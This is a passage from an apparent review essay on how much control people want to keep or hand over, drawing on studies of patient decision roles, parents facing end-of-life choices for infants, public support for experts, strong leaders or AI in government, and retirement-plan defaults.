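- My doctor makes the decision after seriously considering my opinion.
- I leave the decision to my doctor.

Researchers usually combine these into three preferred roles: active for patients who want to make the decision themselves, shared for those who want to make it with the doctor, and passive for those who want the doctor to make it. The passive group therefore includes both patients who want a say and patients who may not.

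Results vary widely even when studies use the same scale. Nizet, Grivel and colleagues (2023), in *Patients' preferences in therapeutic decision-making in digestive oncology*, found that 49 percent of patients at a cancer center in Nantes preferred a passive role. Osmanodja, Spencker and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized trial of electronic health record implemented AI risk prediction*, found that only 8 percent did among people in Berlin whose transplanted kidneys were working poorly. *Involving Patients in Weighting Benefits and Harms of Treatment in Parkinson's Disease* reports a figure of 25 percent.

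| Who should decide | Digestive cancer | Parkinson's disease | Kidney transplant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 1% | 8% | 8% |
| Patient, after considering the doctor's opinion | 7% | 37% | 39% |
| Both together | 43% | 30% | 44% |
| Doctor, after considering the patient's opinion | about 25% | 24% | 8% |
| Doctor | about 25% | 1% | 0% |

In Nantes, half the patients in the passive group still wanted the doctor to consider their opinion. In the other two groups, hardly anybody wanted to leave the decision entirely to the doctor.

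The difference between Nantes and Berlin may come from the decisions patients were considering. The transplant patients were thinking about one decision, what to do if the kidney failed. Their options were dialysis at a clinic or at home, another transplant, or palliative care, and the best option depends a lot on how a person wants to live. The cancer patients answered questions about their treatment in general, which in France specialists usually discuss at a meeting without the patient present.

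*Congruence between patients' preferred and perceived participation in medical decision-making* (Brom, Hopmans and colleagues, 2014) found a similar difference across many studies. When researchers asked about decisions in general, the passive role was the most popular in 12 of 29 groups of patients. When they asked about a specific decision, such as breast cancer surgery, it was the most popular in only 2 of 22. Patients with cancer also preferred a passive role more often than other patients, although only six groups had conditions other than cancer.

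The Berlin patients had volunteered for a trial about shared decisions, so they may have been unusually keen to take part in their care. Both studies were small, with 71 answers in Berlin and 114 in Nantes.

The answer "together" is ambiguous because it doesn't specify who decides if the doctor recommends surgery and the patient would rather wait. Some patients who choose this answer may want a veto, while others may expect to give way. Between 30 and 44 percent of patients in the table chose it, so we can't tell from the scale how many want the final say.

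### Preferences have changed over time

*Patient preferences for shared decisions* (Chewning, Bylund and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 115 studies published between 1980 and 2007. In 63 percent of the studies, most patients preferred to share decisions with their doctors. This was true of 50 percent of the studies from before 2000 and 71 percent of later ones. Changes in how researchers asked the question or which patients they studied could partly explain the increase.

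*A meta-analysis on the role older adults with cancer favour* (2023) combined 33 studies of 17,197 adults and found that patients' preferences moved toward more active roles over the last decade. A change of questionnaire can't explain this more recent shift, because all the studies used the Control Preferences Scale.

According to the meta-analysis, a large majority of cancer patients now prefer an active role, but that majority probably includes many who want to share the decision. *Patients' preferred and perceived level of involvement in decision making* (2021) reviewed 31 studies of cancer patients published between 2009 and 2020. In the median study, 25 percent preferred an active role, 46 percent a shared role and 27 percent a passive role.

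The trend could have occurred even if v, the intrinsic value of control, had stayed the same. Patients can now look up their illness at home, which lowers σ², the term in the delegation inequality for the loss from their own lack of knowledge. They would then delegate less. Doctors may also have made patients more comfortable with deciding by asking for their views more often. Some of the deference that earlier surveys found was therefore probably a response to how medicine worked at the time.

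### Preferred and actual roles

Researchers can also find out whether patients have too much or too little control by comparing the role they wanted with the role they say they had. Brom and colleagues reviewed 44 papers that made this comparison in 52 groups of patients. On average, 60 percent of patients had the role they wanted. In 36 of the groups, most of the patients who didn't have the role they wanted would have preferred more involvement, and in 9 groups most would have preferred less.

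*Kusankha Pamodzi* reports a larger gap among 46 cancer patients in Malawi. Thirty-nine percent wanted involvement they didn't get, and 11 percent had unwanted involvement.

These comparisons depend on what doctors already do. If doctors make nearly all the decisions, few patients can complain of having too much control, even if many would dislike having it. Where patients have more control, those who want less involvement can outnumber those who want more. In one of the studies Brom and colleagues reviewed, 36 percent of 101 American women who faced breast cancer surgery wanted less involvement than they had, and 17 percent wanted more. So the reviews show that too little involvement has been the more common problem, but not that patients would always welcome more.

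The timing of the question also matters. The passive role was the most popular in 12 of the 37 groups who answered after the decision, compared with 2 of the 15 who answered beforehand. Patients may come to trust the doctor during treatment, or may adjust what they say they wanted to match what happened. Patients who answered afterwards were also more likely to report having had their preferred role, which fits the second explanation. But since different patients answered before and after, the comparison can't show that anyone changed their mind.

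### Who leaves decisions to the doctor

Older and less educated patients are usually more willing to let the doctor decide. Arora and McHorney found that the odds of preferring an active role were 6.9 times as high for people aged 35 to 44 as for those aged 75 or older. For example, if 15 percent of the older group preferred an active role, about 55 percent of the younger group would. People with at least 16 years of education had 3.5 times the odds of those with fewer than 12.

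Education made a difference in Chicago too. Seventy-eight percent of patients who had not finished high school preferred to leave decisions to the doctor, compared with 58 percent of those with graduate-level education. Even in the most educated group, most patients preferred this, so people who struggle with medical information can't be the only ones who defer.

Age may matter less than it once did. Arora and McHorney's data were collected from 1986 to 1990, whereas the 2023 meta-analysis found no difference between cancer patients above and below 65. A patient who was 40 in the late 1980s would be in their seventies now. Perhaps people who grew up deferring to doctors have kept doing so, and the apparent effect of aging was partly a difference between generations. *Preferences for involvement in treatment decision making*, an earlier review of cancer studies, found the evidence on age,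 education and health inconclusive.

The evidence on how illness affects preferences is mixed. Arora and McHorney found that people with severe diabetes were less likely to want an active role than people with mild high blood pressure, but people with depression were more likely to want one. *How patients' trust relates to their involvement in medical care* reports that Americans in worse physical health were more likely to want to rely on doctors' judgment, but the correlation was weak (0.11). In Chicago, 71 percent of patients in excellent health and 70 percent of those in poor health preferred to leave decisions to the doctor.

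Patients who trust their doctors are more willing to leave decisions to them, but most patients who want to decide trust their doctors too. In Chicago, 81 percent of patients who preferred to leave decisions to the doctor always had confidence in the doctors treating them, compared with 74 percent of other patients.

Feeling unable to decide is also not the main reason people defer. In Engelberts and colleagues' survey, 80% of patients felt able to make decisions about their life and care most of the time. Those who felt less able were only slightly more likely to want doctors to make all the decisions (correlation of 0.11). More patients wanted the doctors to decide (409) than felt less able to decide themselves (201).

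This weak link makes sense if patients compare themselves with the doctor. A retired accountant may feel able to make decisions and still think an oncologist would make better ones. The question about ability was also broad, so some patients may have been thinking about where to live or whom to see rather than treatment.

Interviews suggest several other reasons for deferring. In *Medical information and decision-making in palliative cancer*, patients trusted their doctors' expertise, saw few realistic alternatives and found complicated choices a burden. In *Shared decision-making experiences regarding urinary diversion among Chinese patients*, people with bladder cancer found the information too complex and worried that they would regret their choice. Some let the doctor decide, while others turned to their adult children, who would care for them after surgery.

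Some patients may not expect to have a choice. In *Decision-Making of Older Patients in Context of the Doctor-Patient Relationship*, a 73-year-old German woman said of her doctor that "if the decisions are important, then he makes them alone anyway." Her answer describes what usually happens, and she might give the same answer even if she wanted a say.

### How much control patients want to give up

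The most consistent result is that patients want a voice in decisions. About 95 percent wanted one in both the 2002 American survey and the recent survey of patients near the end of life, even though the questions and the people were very different. The share who would leave the final say to the doctor ranges from about 6 percent to 71 percent, depending on the wording, the available answers and the decision. No single percentage therefore describes how many patients want to give up control.

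This doesn't mean that patients answer at random. In Berlin, 8 percent of patients preferred a passive role at the start of the trial, and 7 percent preferred one at their last follow-up visit, up to a year later. But preferences can change as people live with an illness. Patients in Nantes who wanted to share decisions had known about their cancer for a median of 24 months, compared with 11 months for those who preferred a passive role. People may become more confident as they learn about their disease, but the researchers tested many possible links, so this difference could be due to chance.

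The wish for a voice also isn't clear evidence that patients value control for its own sake. A patient who tells her doctor that she lives alone and can't drive may get a more suitable treatment. In the delegation inequality, this reduces b², the loss from a delegate whose choices don't suit her. She may then be happier to let the doctor decide.

The wish to defer is equally weak evidence against control having intrinsic value, since patients may only want the doctor's knowledge or relief from effort and regret. Patients who leave decisions to the doctor also keep more control than their answers suggest, because in most countries a competent adult can refuse a treatment even after asking the doctor to choose. None of these surveys included a question about giving up that right, and someone who lets a surgeon choose the operation might be horrified if the surgeon went ahead after they had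 said no.

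## How choosers and non-choosers fare afterwards

Surveys of preferred roles measure what patients want, so they can't predict how patients will fare once they get it. A patient who asks the doctor to decide may be grateful a year later or may feel shut out, and one who insists on deciding may come to regret it. To study these outcomes, researchers compare people who made a decision with people who had someone else make it.

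### Parents of dying infants

In *Tragic Choices*, Botti, Orfali and Iyengar (2009) studied decisions about whether to withdraw life support from newborn babies. Parents made this decision in the American intensive care units, while in the French units doctors made it and assumed the parents' consent. The researchers analyzed nine interviews with American parents and ten with French parents. All had lost a baby after a decision to limit treatment, and the researchers contacted them two or three months later.

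The American parents generally described more grief, and several blamed themselves. One said she felt she had "played a part in an execution." Another kept asking herself what would have happened if the ventilator had stayed on. None of the French parents mentioned guilt, and they often described the decision as a way to end their baby's suffering.

Most of the American parents seemed satisfied to have taken part in treatment decisions but wished they hadn't had to make this one. Some French parents were relieved that the doctors had decided, while others were upset that nobody had asked them. One French mother said she preferred the doctors to decide, but that they shouldn't decide alone. Parents in both countries wanted to know about their baby's condition and the possible treatments.

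The two countries differ in more than who decides. The American parents dealt with medical teams that changed more often, which may have made their experience worse. The French parents seemed to trust medical expertise more, and their doctors told them less about the alternatives. American doctors often offered to withdraw treatment only when the baby was very likely to die anyway, so parents may have felt responsible for a death they could not have prevented. Nineteen interviews are too few to separate the effects of these differences.

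### Students in the parents' place

Botti and colleagues ran three experiments in which students at Cornell University imagined being the parent of Julie, a premature baby with a brain hemorrhage. If the doctors withdrew life support, Julie would die. If they continued it, she had a 60 percent chance of surviving, but if she survived, she would never speak, walk or interact with others.

In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 177 students to three groups. One group chose whether to continue or withdraw treatment. For the second group, the doctors explained both options and then decided to withdraw treatment. For the third, the doctors announced the same decision without mentioning that treatment could continue. Of the students who could choose, 71 percent withdrew treatment. The table compares their average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 9, with those of the other two groups.

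| Rating | Student chose | Doctors explained both options and chose | Doctors chose without mentioning the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative feelings | 7.4 | 6.6 | 7.5 |
| Confidence that the decision was best | 6.8 | 5.6 | 5.4 |
| Liked their own role | 1.6 | 6.5 | 5.8 |
| Would rather have had the other role | 2.7 | 4.8 | 4.5 |

Students who chose were more confident that the decision was right than those whose doctors explained both options, but they felt worse. Regret theory doesn't explain this well, because it assumes that people suffer when another option might have been better. The choosers felt bad about an option they thought was best, which is closer to guilt.

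Leaving the decision to the doctors made students feel better only if the doctors explained the alternative. This fits the interviews, in which French parents wanted information about a decision they didn't make.

The last two rows of the table seem to conflict. Students who had to choose disliked it about as much as the scale allowed, but few wanted the doctors to choose instead. Students whose doctors chose were fairly content, yet they were more willing to switch and make the choice themselves. Botti and colleagues suggest that people are torn between the pain of making such a decision and a moral duty to make it. A parent who feels this duty may refuse to delegate even if they don't value control for its own sake.

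The Cornell students also had no say in who decided, which people may resent even if they would gladly delegate. Botti and colleagues note that participants in a 1995 study by Barbara Kahn and Jonathan Baron could choose to delegate, and were willing to hand hypothetical treatment decisions to doctors.

In the second experiment, with 146 students, the doctors who decided for one group kept Julie on life support, which was the less popular option. As in the first experiment, students who made the choice themselves felt worse, at 7.0 compared with 6.3. But about 70 percent of them had chosen to let Julie die, so the two groups were partly reacting to different outcomes.

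In the third experiment, with 145 students, some of the doctors added that they thought withdrawing treatment was the only option. Without this remark, students who chose felt worse (7.4) than those who didn't (6.4). With it, the ratings were 6.8 for students who chose and 6.9 for those who didn't. The remark had no significant effect on how many students chose to withdraw treatment.

Botti and colleagues conclude that strong medical advice can make people feel less responsible while leaving them the choice. But nearly half of the change came from the students who didn't choose, who felt worse when they heard the remark. The theory that advice relieves people of responsibility doesn't explain why they felt worse. Real parents might also find it much harder than students to go against such firm advice, which would leave them little choice.

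### Good options and bad options

Choosing can also make people less satisfied when much less is at stake. In *The Psychological Pleasure and Pain of Choosing*, Botti and Iyengar (2004) found that people who chose were more satisfied than people who didn't when the options were attractive, but less satisfied when the options were unattractive. Participants had not predicted this reversal, and preferred to choose even when it would leave them less satisfied. The difference appeared before anyone had experienced the result, so a disappointing result can't be the whole explanation.

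One possible reason choosers and non-choosers fare differently is that people credit themselves for good choices and blame themselves for bad ones. Botti and McGill (2006), in *When Choosing Is Not Deciding*, found that choosing made people happier with good results and unhappier with bad ones, but only when the options were clearly different. Someone who picks one of several nearly identical bad coffees has little reason to feel responsible for the taste.

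If so, people may delegate most readily when delegating adds least to their satisfaction. For example, the students who let Steffel and Williams's experimenter choose between similar earphones would probably have been just as happy with a pair they had picked themselves.

People also don't always benefit from choosing something pleasant. In *Choosing from an Optimal Number of Options*, Onuma and Sakai (2019) gave 50 Japanese students the same iced tea twice and told them they had chosen one cup and the experimenter had chosen the other. Students preferred "their" tea when they had chosen from 9 varieties, but not when they had chosen from 3 or 12. In a similar experiment with curry, the 31 participants showed no clear preference for the curry they had chosen. These samples are too small to establish an ideal number of options.

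Culture may matter more. *Choice freedom* (Botti, Iyengar and McGill, 2022) describes an experiment in which European American schoolchildren enjoyed a math task more and did better at it when they chose it than when someone assigned it to them. Asian American children enjoyed the task more and did better when a member of their own group assigned it than when they chose it themselves. A difference like this could also explain part of the gap between the American and French parents.

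A parent who is glad that doctors made one painful decision for her might still do badly if she had little control over everyday matters, such as when she eats and sleeps. The same review reports that hospital patients and older people in institutions became more passive and depressed when they had little influence over their days.

### Relatives who decide for a patient

Adults often have to make medical decisions for a relative who is unconscious or too ill to decide. Wendler and Rid (2011), in *Systematic Review*, examined how this affects the people who decide. HealthDay's *Proxy decision makers may have lasting emotional burden* reports that the review covered 40 studies of 2,854 people and that the effects often lasted months and sometimes years.

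Relias Media's *Making health decisions for others not easy on surrogate* reports that at least a third of these people suffered emotionally from making the decision, most often from stress, guilt or doubt about whether they had chosen correctly. Nine of the studies also found benefits, such as satisfaction at having helped the patient. Relatives of a seriously ill patient would often be distressed even if a doctor made every decision, so it is hard to tell how much of the burden comes from deciding.

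Doubts about letting someone else decide are often reasonable. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a review of research, found that relatives and other chosen representatives wrongly predicted what treatment patients would want at the end of life in a third of cases.

Knowing what the patient would have wanted was the factor that most commonly eased the burden. A daughter whose father told her he never wanted a ventilator may still have to tell the doctors to remove it, but she is carrying out his decision. She still has the authority but less of the responsibility, which suggests that some relatives find the responsibility harder to bear than the authority.

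### Cancer patients whose doctors decided

These studies suggest that people may feel better if someone else makes a painful decision, but a much larger study of patients found the opposite. Kenneth Kehl and colleagues surveyed 5,315 Americans with lung or colorectal cancer, few of whom wanted the doctor in control, and asked them who had made 10,817 decisions about surgery, chemotherapy and radiation. *Most cancer patients prefer shared decision making* reports that patients said they had made 39 percent of the decisions themselves and shared 44 percent with their doctors, while their doctors had controlled the other 17 percent. Patients rated their care excellent, the top rating, in 68 percent of cases, but were less likely to rate it highly when the doctor had controlled the decision than when they had shared it.

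In a commentary on the study, Sarah Hawley and Reshma Jagsi point out that, contrary to earlier research, patients rated their care better after shared decisions even if they had wanted a less active role. This suggests that the lower ratings did not come only from patients who wanted a say and didn't get one. But only about 320 patients had wanted the doctor to control decisions, so the finding is less certain for them than for the whole group.

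Patients also rated their doctors' communication lower when the doctor had controlled the decision. Hawley and Jagsi consider this less surprising, because the communication questions covered things doctors are likely to leave out when they don't share a decision. The ratings of overall care are more informative.

Even those ratings don't show that sharing decisions improved anyone's care. A patient who likes her surgeon may remember a decision as shared when the surgeon mostly made it. Doctors may also take more control when a patient is very ill and has only one realistic treatment. Very ill patients may be less satisfied for other reasons. In Chicago, Ruhnke and colleagues found that the odds of being dissatisfied with overall care were about 1.6 times as high for hospital patients in poor health as for those in excellent health.

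In the same survey, patients who wanted to leave decisions to their doctors were more trusting and more satisfied with their care. Among those who definitely agreed that they preferred this, 7.3 percent rated their care as fair or poor, compared with 14.2 percent of those who definitely disagreed. Both differences remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, health and other characteristics.

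Patients stated their preference soon after they arrived and rated their care 30 days after they left, so their treatment during that stay probably didn't cause the preference. But the survey did not record who actually made the decisions. Patients who wanted to decide may have expected more from their doctors, had bad experiences in the past or not been given the role they wanted. Trusting her doctor can make a patient more satisfied, and being asked for her opinion can increase her satisfaction further.

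### Helping patients take part

Randomly assigning real patients to decide or not would give clearer evidence, but researchers rarely do this. More often, they test programs that encourage patients to take part in decisions, and these programs change other things too.

*A mixed methods systematic review of cancer treatment decision-making in vulnerable populations* (Blanchard, McInerney and colleagues) covers decision aids, tools such as leaflets and videos that explain treatment options. The aids reduced patients' uncertainty and discomfort about the choice in six of seven studies and improved their knowledge in five of seven, but increased shared decision-making in only three of five. The benefits may therefore come from understanding the options, which would help even a patient who then asks the doctor to choose.

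Blanchard and colleagues left out studies that measured only regret or satisfaction, so their review can't establish whether patients who take part in decisions regret their treatment less. In the interviews they reviewed, patients described a heavy emotional burden, and none of the decision aids included structured counseling.

*Effects of a shared decision making intervention for older adults* compared 105 patients with several chronic conditions who received usual care with 108 who received help to share decisions. About 53 percent of each group said they had played an active role. Both groups had similarly low levels of uncertainty about their decisions, and the share who had the role they wanted didn't differ significantly. The program hardly changed patients' roles, so its results are poor evidence about whether a more active role would help them.

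The evidence on physical health is also unsettled. Ruhnke and colleagues cite research in which patients who took part in decisions had better outcomes, but they describe the link between patients' desire to take part and their outcomes as inconsistent.

### Wanting one role and faring better in another

People who choose between bad options and end up less satisfied may have mispredicted how they would feel. Botti and Iyengar's participants expected choosing to make them more satisfied, so their preference for choosing is weak evidence that they value control for its own sake. *Choice freedom* compares this preference to a rule of thumb that usually works but that people apply too widely.

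But bad predictions don't fully explain why people keep painful decisions for themselves. The same review reports that people still preferred to choose after learning about the downsides of choosing. The students who imagined deciding for Julie had just reported how bad it felt, and most still didn't want the doctors to decide. They may have valued the authority itself or thought a good parent had to decide.

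Kehl's patients who wanted the doctor in control but were happier with shared decisions may have underestimated how much they would like taking part. Or they may have wanted a voice but been content for the doctor to have the final say, as many patients near the end of life seem to be. In that case they were right about what they wanted, and a doctor who took their answer as a wish to be left out would have misunderstood them.

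## Surveys of citizens about leaving government to others

Citizens already leave most public decisions to representatives whom they can vote out. Surveys have asked whether citizens want more say in those decisions or would rather leave them to experts, strong leaders or machines.

### Stealth democracy

In their book *Stealth Democracy* (2002), the political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse argued that most Americans would prefer not to take part in politics at all. They based this on focus groups in 1997 and a national survey in 1998, which Theiss-Morse summarizes in *The Perils of Voice and the Desire for Stealth Democracy* (2002).

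In the survey, 86 percent agreed that politicians would do more good if they would "stop talking and just take action," and 60 percent agreed that compromise is really just selling out one's principles. Nearly a third agreed that government would run better if it left decisions to "successful business people," and a similar share said the same of "non-elected, independent experts rather than politicians or the people." Nearly half agreed with at least one of these last two statements.

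Many people in the focus groups described politics as a chore. One woman who had gone to a city council meeting because a class required it said she no longer went: "Wheel of Fortune is on. I'm comfortable. It's cold out."

Theiss-Morse thinks people dislike political debate partly because they overestimate how much everyone agrees. Eighty percent of survey respondents believed Americans broadly agreed on the country's most important problem, but only 6.5 percent named crime, the most common answer. People who think everyone has the same goals may see debate as bickering and government as a management job that a competent expert could do.

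Hibbing and Theiss-Morse argue that people want unselfish leaders who understand ordinary lives, but they don't claim that people want to give up all control. In their account, people also want to be sure that leaders would take them seriously if they did step in, much like Walker's patient, who wants the doctor to offer her a choice even if she doesn't make it. People get involved reluctantly, they argue, to restrain leaders who serve themselves.

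### An invitation from Congress

In *Who Wants To Deliberate*, Neblo, Esterling and colleagues (2010) agree that many people dislike politics, but argue that these people dislike the kind of involvement they are offered.

The two accounts differ on what would happen if politics became cleaner. People should lose interest if they get involved only to restrain selfish leaders, but should become more interested if selfish leaders put them off. Neblo and colleagues asked 404 Americans how interested they would be in getting involved if self-serving officials and special interests had less influence, and how interested they would be if those groups had more. Only 8 percent said they would be less interested if politics were cleaner and more interested if it were dirtier. Sixty-two percent said the reverse, and 30 percent gave the same answer to both questions.

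This test may exaggerate the gap. People had to say they would be either more or less interested, even if their interest would not change, and it is easy to promise to take part if things were better.

The researchers also made a real offer, inviting people in 13 congressional districts in 2006 to discuss immigration policy online with their own member of Congress. Sixty-five percent agreed to take part. The researchers gave some of these people a date and time, and 34 percent of that group turned up. That suggests that about 22 percent of everyone invited would have attended, which is a lot for an event that also involved background reading and four surveys, though most people would still have stayed away.

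People who agreed with the "stealth" statements were more likely than others to accept a real invitation. This was a surprise because, in a separate survey about imaginary sessions, the chance to meet a member of Congress had attracted most people but made no difference to this group. Neblo and colleagues suggest that the real invitation persuaded them that this particular politician wanted to listen. Younger people, members of racial minorities and people with lower incomes, who tend to take less part in ordinary politics, were keener than others on the imaginary sessions.

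These results are evidence against the view that people who are fed up with politics simply want to be left alone. However, among those who accepted the invitation, people with stealth attitudes were not clearly more or less likely to attend. Neblo and colleagues think attendance depended mostly on chance, such as whether people were free that day.

The people who attended could give their views, but the member of Congress still cast the vote. Many of them may have wanted no more than that, like the patients who want the doctor to consult them and then decide. Among the 17 percent who had little or no interest in the imaginary sessions, 42 percent felt they didn't know enough to take part, and 26 percent objected that the discussion wouldn't lead to a binding decision.

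Having a voice can make people feel worse. In an experiment by Hibbing and Theiss-Morse, people who had told a self-interested decision maker what they wanted were more upset by the outcome than people who had no chance to speak. By contrast, 95 percent of people who met their member of Congress thought such meetings were very valuable to democracy. They had volunteered, so they were probably easier to please. Another possible reason for the difference is that people may value a voice only when they think the listener might act on it.

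### Changing the statements

Neblo and colleagues also repeated the four stealth democracy statements in 2006, adding a "neither agree nor disagree" option and an opposing statement for each.

| Stealth statement | Agreed in 1998 | Agreed in 2006, with a neutral option | Opposing statement | Agreed in 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials should stop talking and act | 86% | 66% | Officials should debate major changes thoroughly | 92% |
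| Compromise is selling out | 60% | 43% | Willingness to compromise is important | 83% |
| Leave decisions to business people | 32% | 18% | Government and business should run differently | 73% |
| Leave decisions to unelected experts | 31% | 13% | The people and their representatives should have the final say | 80% |

Many people agreed with both statements about debate or both about compromise. They may think officials should debate in general but that Congress wastes its time. Support for business people and experts looks much weaker when people can give a neutral answer. In follow-up interviews, many who liked the idea of business people in charge meant that they would make good candidates for office, and didn't want oil executives to write energy policy.

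*Are Stealth Democrats Really Committed to Democracy?* (2022) suggests a less innocent explanation, that some people who want less debate want their own side to win. It uses a 2018 survey of 1,500 Americans, in which people who felt uncomfortable when others argued about politics agreed slightly more with the stealth statements, by 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. People with the most support for aggressive leaders who "bend the rules" to protect people like them scored 0.38 higher than people with the least. Some of this gap may come from people who tend to agree with any statement, since agreeing raised their score on both scales. If the explanation is right, these people expect b², the loss from a delegate with different aims in the delegation inequality, to be small. They might feel differently if the other side's leader had the same powers.

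### Experts and strong leaders

Pew Research Center's *Attitudes toward different types of government systems* (2024) reports the results of a 2023 survey in which people in 24 countries rated various systems as good or bad ways to govern. The UnPopulist's *Americans May Be Turning Against Representative Democracy* quotes some of the survey's wording.

| System | Median share who called it good |
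|---|---|
| "representatives elected by citizens decide what becomes law" | 77% |
| citizens vote directly on major issues | 70% |
| "experts, not elected officials, make decisions" | 58% |
| "a strong leader can make decisions without interference" from the legislature or courts | 26% |
| "the military rules the country" | 15% |

People rated each system separately, so they could approve of more than one. In a country with these median figures, at least 35 percent would have to approve of both elected representatives and experts who replace them.

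Direct voting on issues and rule by experts are both popular, although the first would give ordinary people more authority and the second would give them less. This is perhaps because both take decisions away from politicians. Support for rule by experts may therefore be partly a protest against current politicians and partly a real wish to hand over authority. If so, support should fall when a survey question makes clear what people would lose, and the remaining support should come from people who do want to hand over authority.

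Support for rule by experts also depends on how well people think experts perform. Among Americans who thought public health officials had handled the pandemic well, 59 percent approved of rule by experts, compared with 35 percent of those who thought the officials had handled it badly. We would expect this difference if people care mainly about results.

The question about a strong leader removes the legislature and the courts but doesn't mention elections, so someone might picture a president who governs freely for four years and then faces the voters. In *Elections Without Constraints?*, Neundorf, Dahlum and colleagues (2026) asked more than 35,000 people in 32 countries to compare imaginary countries. People consistently gave priority to free and fair elections but cared less about limits on the executive. Caring less about those limits is still dangerous, since a leader without them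 may be able to rig the next election, but it is not the same as wanting to give up voting.

People can also approve of a strong leader without preferring one to democracy. In the United States, 26 percent approved in the Pew survey, but Kettering Foundation's *Is Democracy Working?* (2026) reports that in 2025 only one in ten Americans disagreed that democracy is the best form of government, while 23 percent were neutral.

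### Trading elections for income

In *The Value of Income, Safety and Elections across the World*, Adserà, Arenas and Boix (2026) measured how much people would want in return for giving up elections. In eight countries, they showed people eight pairs of imaginary societies and asked them to pick one from each pair. The societies differed at random in seven ways, including the person's own income, how safe the streets were, and whether "people choose the national government through free elections."

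In every country, people were more likely to pick a society if it had free elections. The increase was 9 percentage points in China, 10 in India, 15 in Singapore, 19 in the Philippines, about 25 in Mexico, South Africa and the United States, and 49 in Argentina. For comparison, raising a person's own income by the national average increased the likelihood by 20 to 30 points.

Adserà and colleagues estimate that the average Chinese participant would give up free elections for an income rise of a quarter to a third of the national average. The average American would want a rise of two to three times the national average, or roughly $12,000 to $18,000 a month. The American figure is rough because the largest difference between any two incomes on offer was about 2.5 times the average.

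People's views on strong leaders predicted these choices poorly. Mexicans were evenly split on whether a strong leader would be good, and only a quarter of Americans approved, yet elections affected choices about equally in both countries. This suggests that many Mexicans who approved were protesting, or were imagining a leader they could vote out. In India, where two-thirds approved of a strong leader and about eight in ten approved of rule by experts, elections affected choices much less. More of that support may be sincere, although the experiment covered only urban Indians.

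This method resembles the experiments that measured the monetary value people place on the right to decide, but the money here was hypothetical. It also doesn't isolate the value people place on elections for their own sake. The researchers specified income, safety and health care, but respondents may have assumed that a society without elections would be more corrupt or less free.

### AI in government

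A low opinion of politicians can also make AI look attractive. The World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019) describes a survey in which a quarter of Europeans said they would prefer AI to politicians for making policy decisions. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* reported that 58 percent of people in its 2025 surveys trusted AI chatbots more than they trusted their elected representatives. Thirty-seven percent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their representatives.

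In a later survey of 1,103 people in 69 countries, the Collective Intelligence Project also asked how people would most like to handle decisions in their community. Only 3.7 percent wanted an AI to decide for them, and 8.4 percent wanted a human to do so. About half, 49.7 percent, wanted to decide themselves with an AI helping them understand the issues. Although 36.6 percent thought AI could decide better than their representatives, at most about a tenth of that group could have wanted it to decide for them. Most people who rate AI above politicians are apparently criticizing politicians or praising AI's abilities rather than asking for AI to be in charge.

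Sixty-six percent said AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, even if it would decide more accurately than humans. A popular reason was that humans should decide because they are the ones affected. This is some evidence that people care who has authority for reasons other than results. But accuracy is only one kind of good result, and people may not have believed that AI would be more accurate.

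People can also say in a survey that they want to decide for themselves without having to do the work of deciding. When another question offered a choice between a long in-person meeting and an AI that quickly applied existing rules, 33 percent preferred the AI. The participants were mostly under 35, urban and used to being online, so they don't represent the world's population.

People in wealthier countries have doubts about AI even when governments stay in charge of it. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports on a 2025 survey that asked about six possible benefits of government use of AI, such as lower costs and fair treatment. Thirty-five percent of people were not confident of any of them. Thirty-seven percent were confident that humans would keep the final say in critical areas, and 36 percent were not.

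People who reject current politics may still want more influence. In the OECD countries, only 31 percent felt the political system gave people like them a say. In the Collective Intelligence Project's later survey, 49 percent said one of the main things keeping them out of community decisions was that their view wouldn't change anything. As in Neblo and colleagues' research, some people who seem to want to leave decisions to others may instead believe that taking part is pointless.

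### Delegates whom voters can't remove

Voters can take back the authority they give an elected representative. Support for rule by experts would be stronger evidence that people don't value control if they also meant to give up that right, but Pew's question doesn't show whether they did. Some people may have imagined something like a central bank, whose unelected governors must follow laws that elected politicians can change. Their approval would be weak evidence that they consent to concentrated power.

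Hibbing and Theiss-Morse's statement about "non-elected, independent experts" comes closer to the idea of leaving government to others, and only 13 percent of respondents agreed with it when they could choose a neutral answer. Adserà and colleagues asked about losing elections altogether, and on average people in all eight countries wanted something in return.

Even so, wanting to keep elections doesn't prove that people value control for its own sake. A single voter hardly ever decides a national election, but she shares the power to remove bad leaders, which is useful to her even if she would be glad never to think about politics again.

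## Defaults and what it means that people keep them

Researchers have records of millions of workers who keep the retirement fund that their employer picked. These workers have their own money at stake, unlike people who tell an interviewer that experts should decide. But the records show only that the workers did nothing, which can happen for many reasons. They are therefore weaker evidence than they seem to be that people are happy to let others decide.

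### Automatic enrollment

Under automatic enrollment, an employer puts new workers into a savings plan unless they opt out. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large American company that introduced this policy in 1998. By the middle of 1999, 49 percent of workers hired in the year before the change were saving in the company's 401(k) plan, compared with 86 percent of those hired afterwards, even though the later hires had had less time to join.

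Unless these newer workers asked for something else, the company put 3 percent of their pay into a money market fund, which is very safe but earns little. Of those who were saving, 61 percent had kept both the rate and the fund. Hardly anyone hired earlier had picked that combination.

The long-run effect on savings is much smaller than these figures suggest. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, studied nine companies that introduced automatic enrollment, automatic yearly increases in saving, or both. They compared 62,430 workers hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. Extrapolating from workers' first year, much as early studies did, gives an estimated increase in saving of 2.6 percent of income. The researchers' most complete estimate is 0.6 percent.

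Part of the difference arises when people change jobs. Workers who left withdrew 42 percent of their balances in cash, and many lost employer contributions because they hadn't stayed long enough to keep them. Workers were also less passive than the early results implied. Those who had to sign up themselves raised their savings over time and closed much of the gap.

Many workers also rejected the automatic increases. In 21 plans that raised workers' savings every year unless they objected, only 43 percent of workers accepted the first increase and 29 percent the third. Acceptance was higher, at 60 to 63 percent, in a larger group of plans run by the investment firm Vanguard. Choi and colleagues suggest that workers in the 21 plans they studied may have been more aware of the date of each increase.

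### Five reasons to keep a default

People may keep a default because they mean to change it but haven't, have forgotten about it, take it as advice, agree with it, or don't want to choose. Only the last is a wish for less control. Each reason predicts different behavior in other circumstances.

| Reason | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|
| Inertia | They say they want something else, and they act once they have a deadline |
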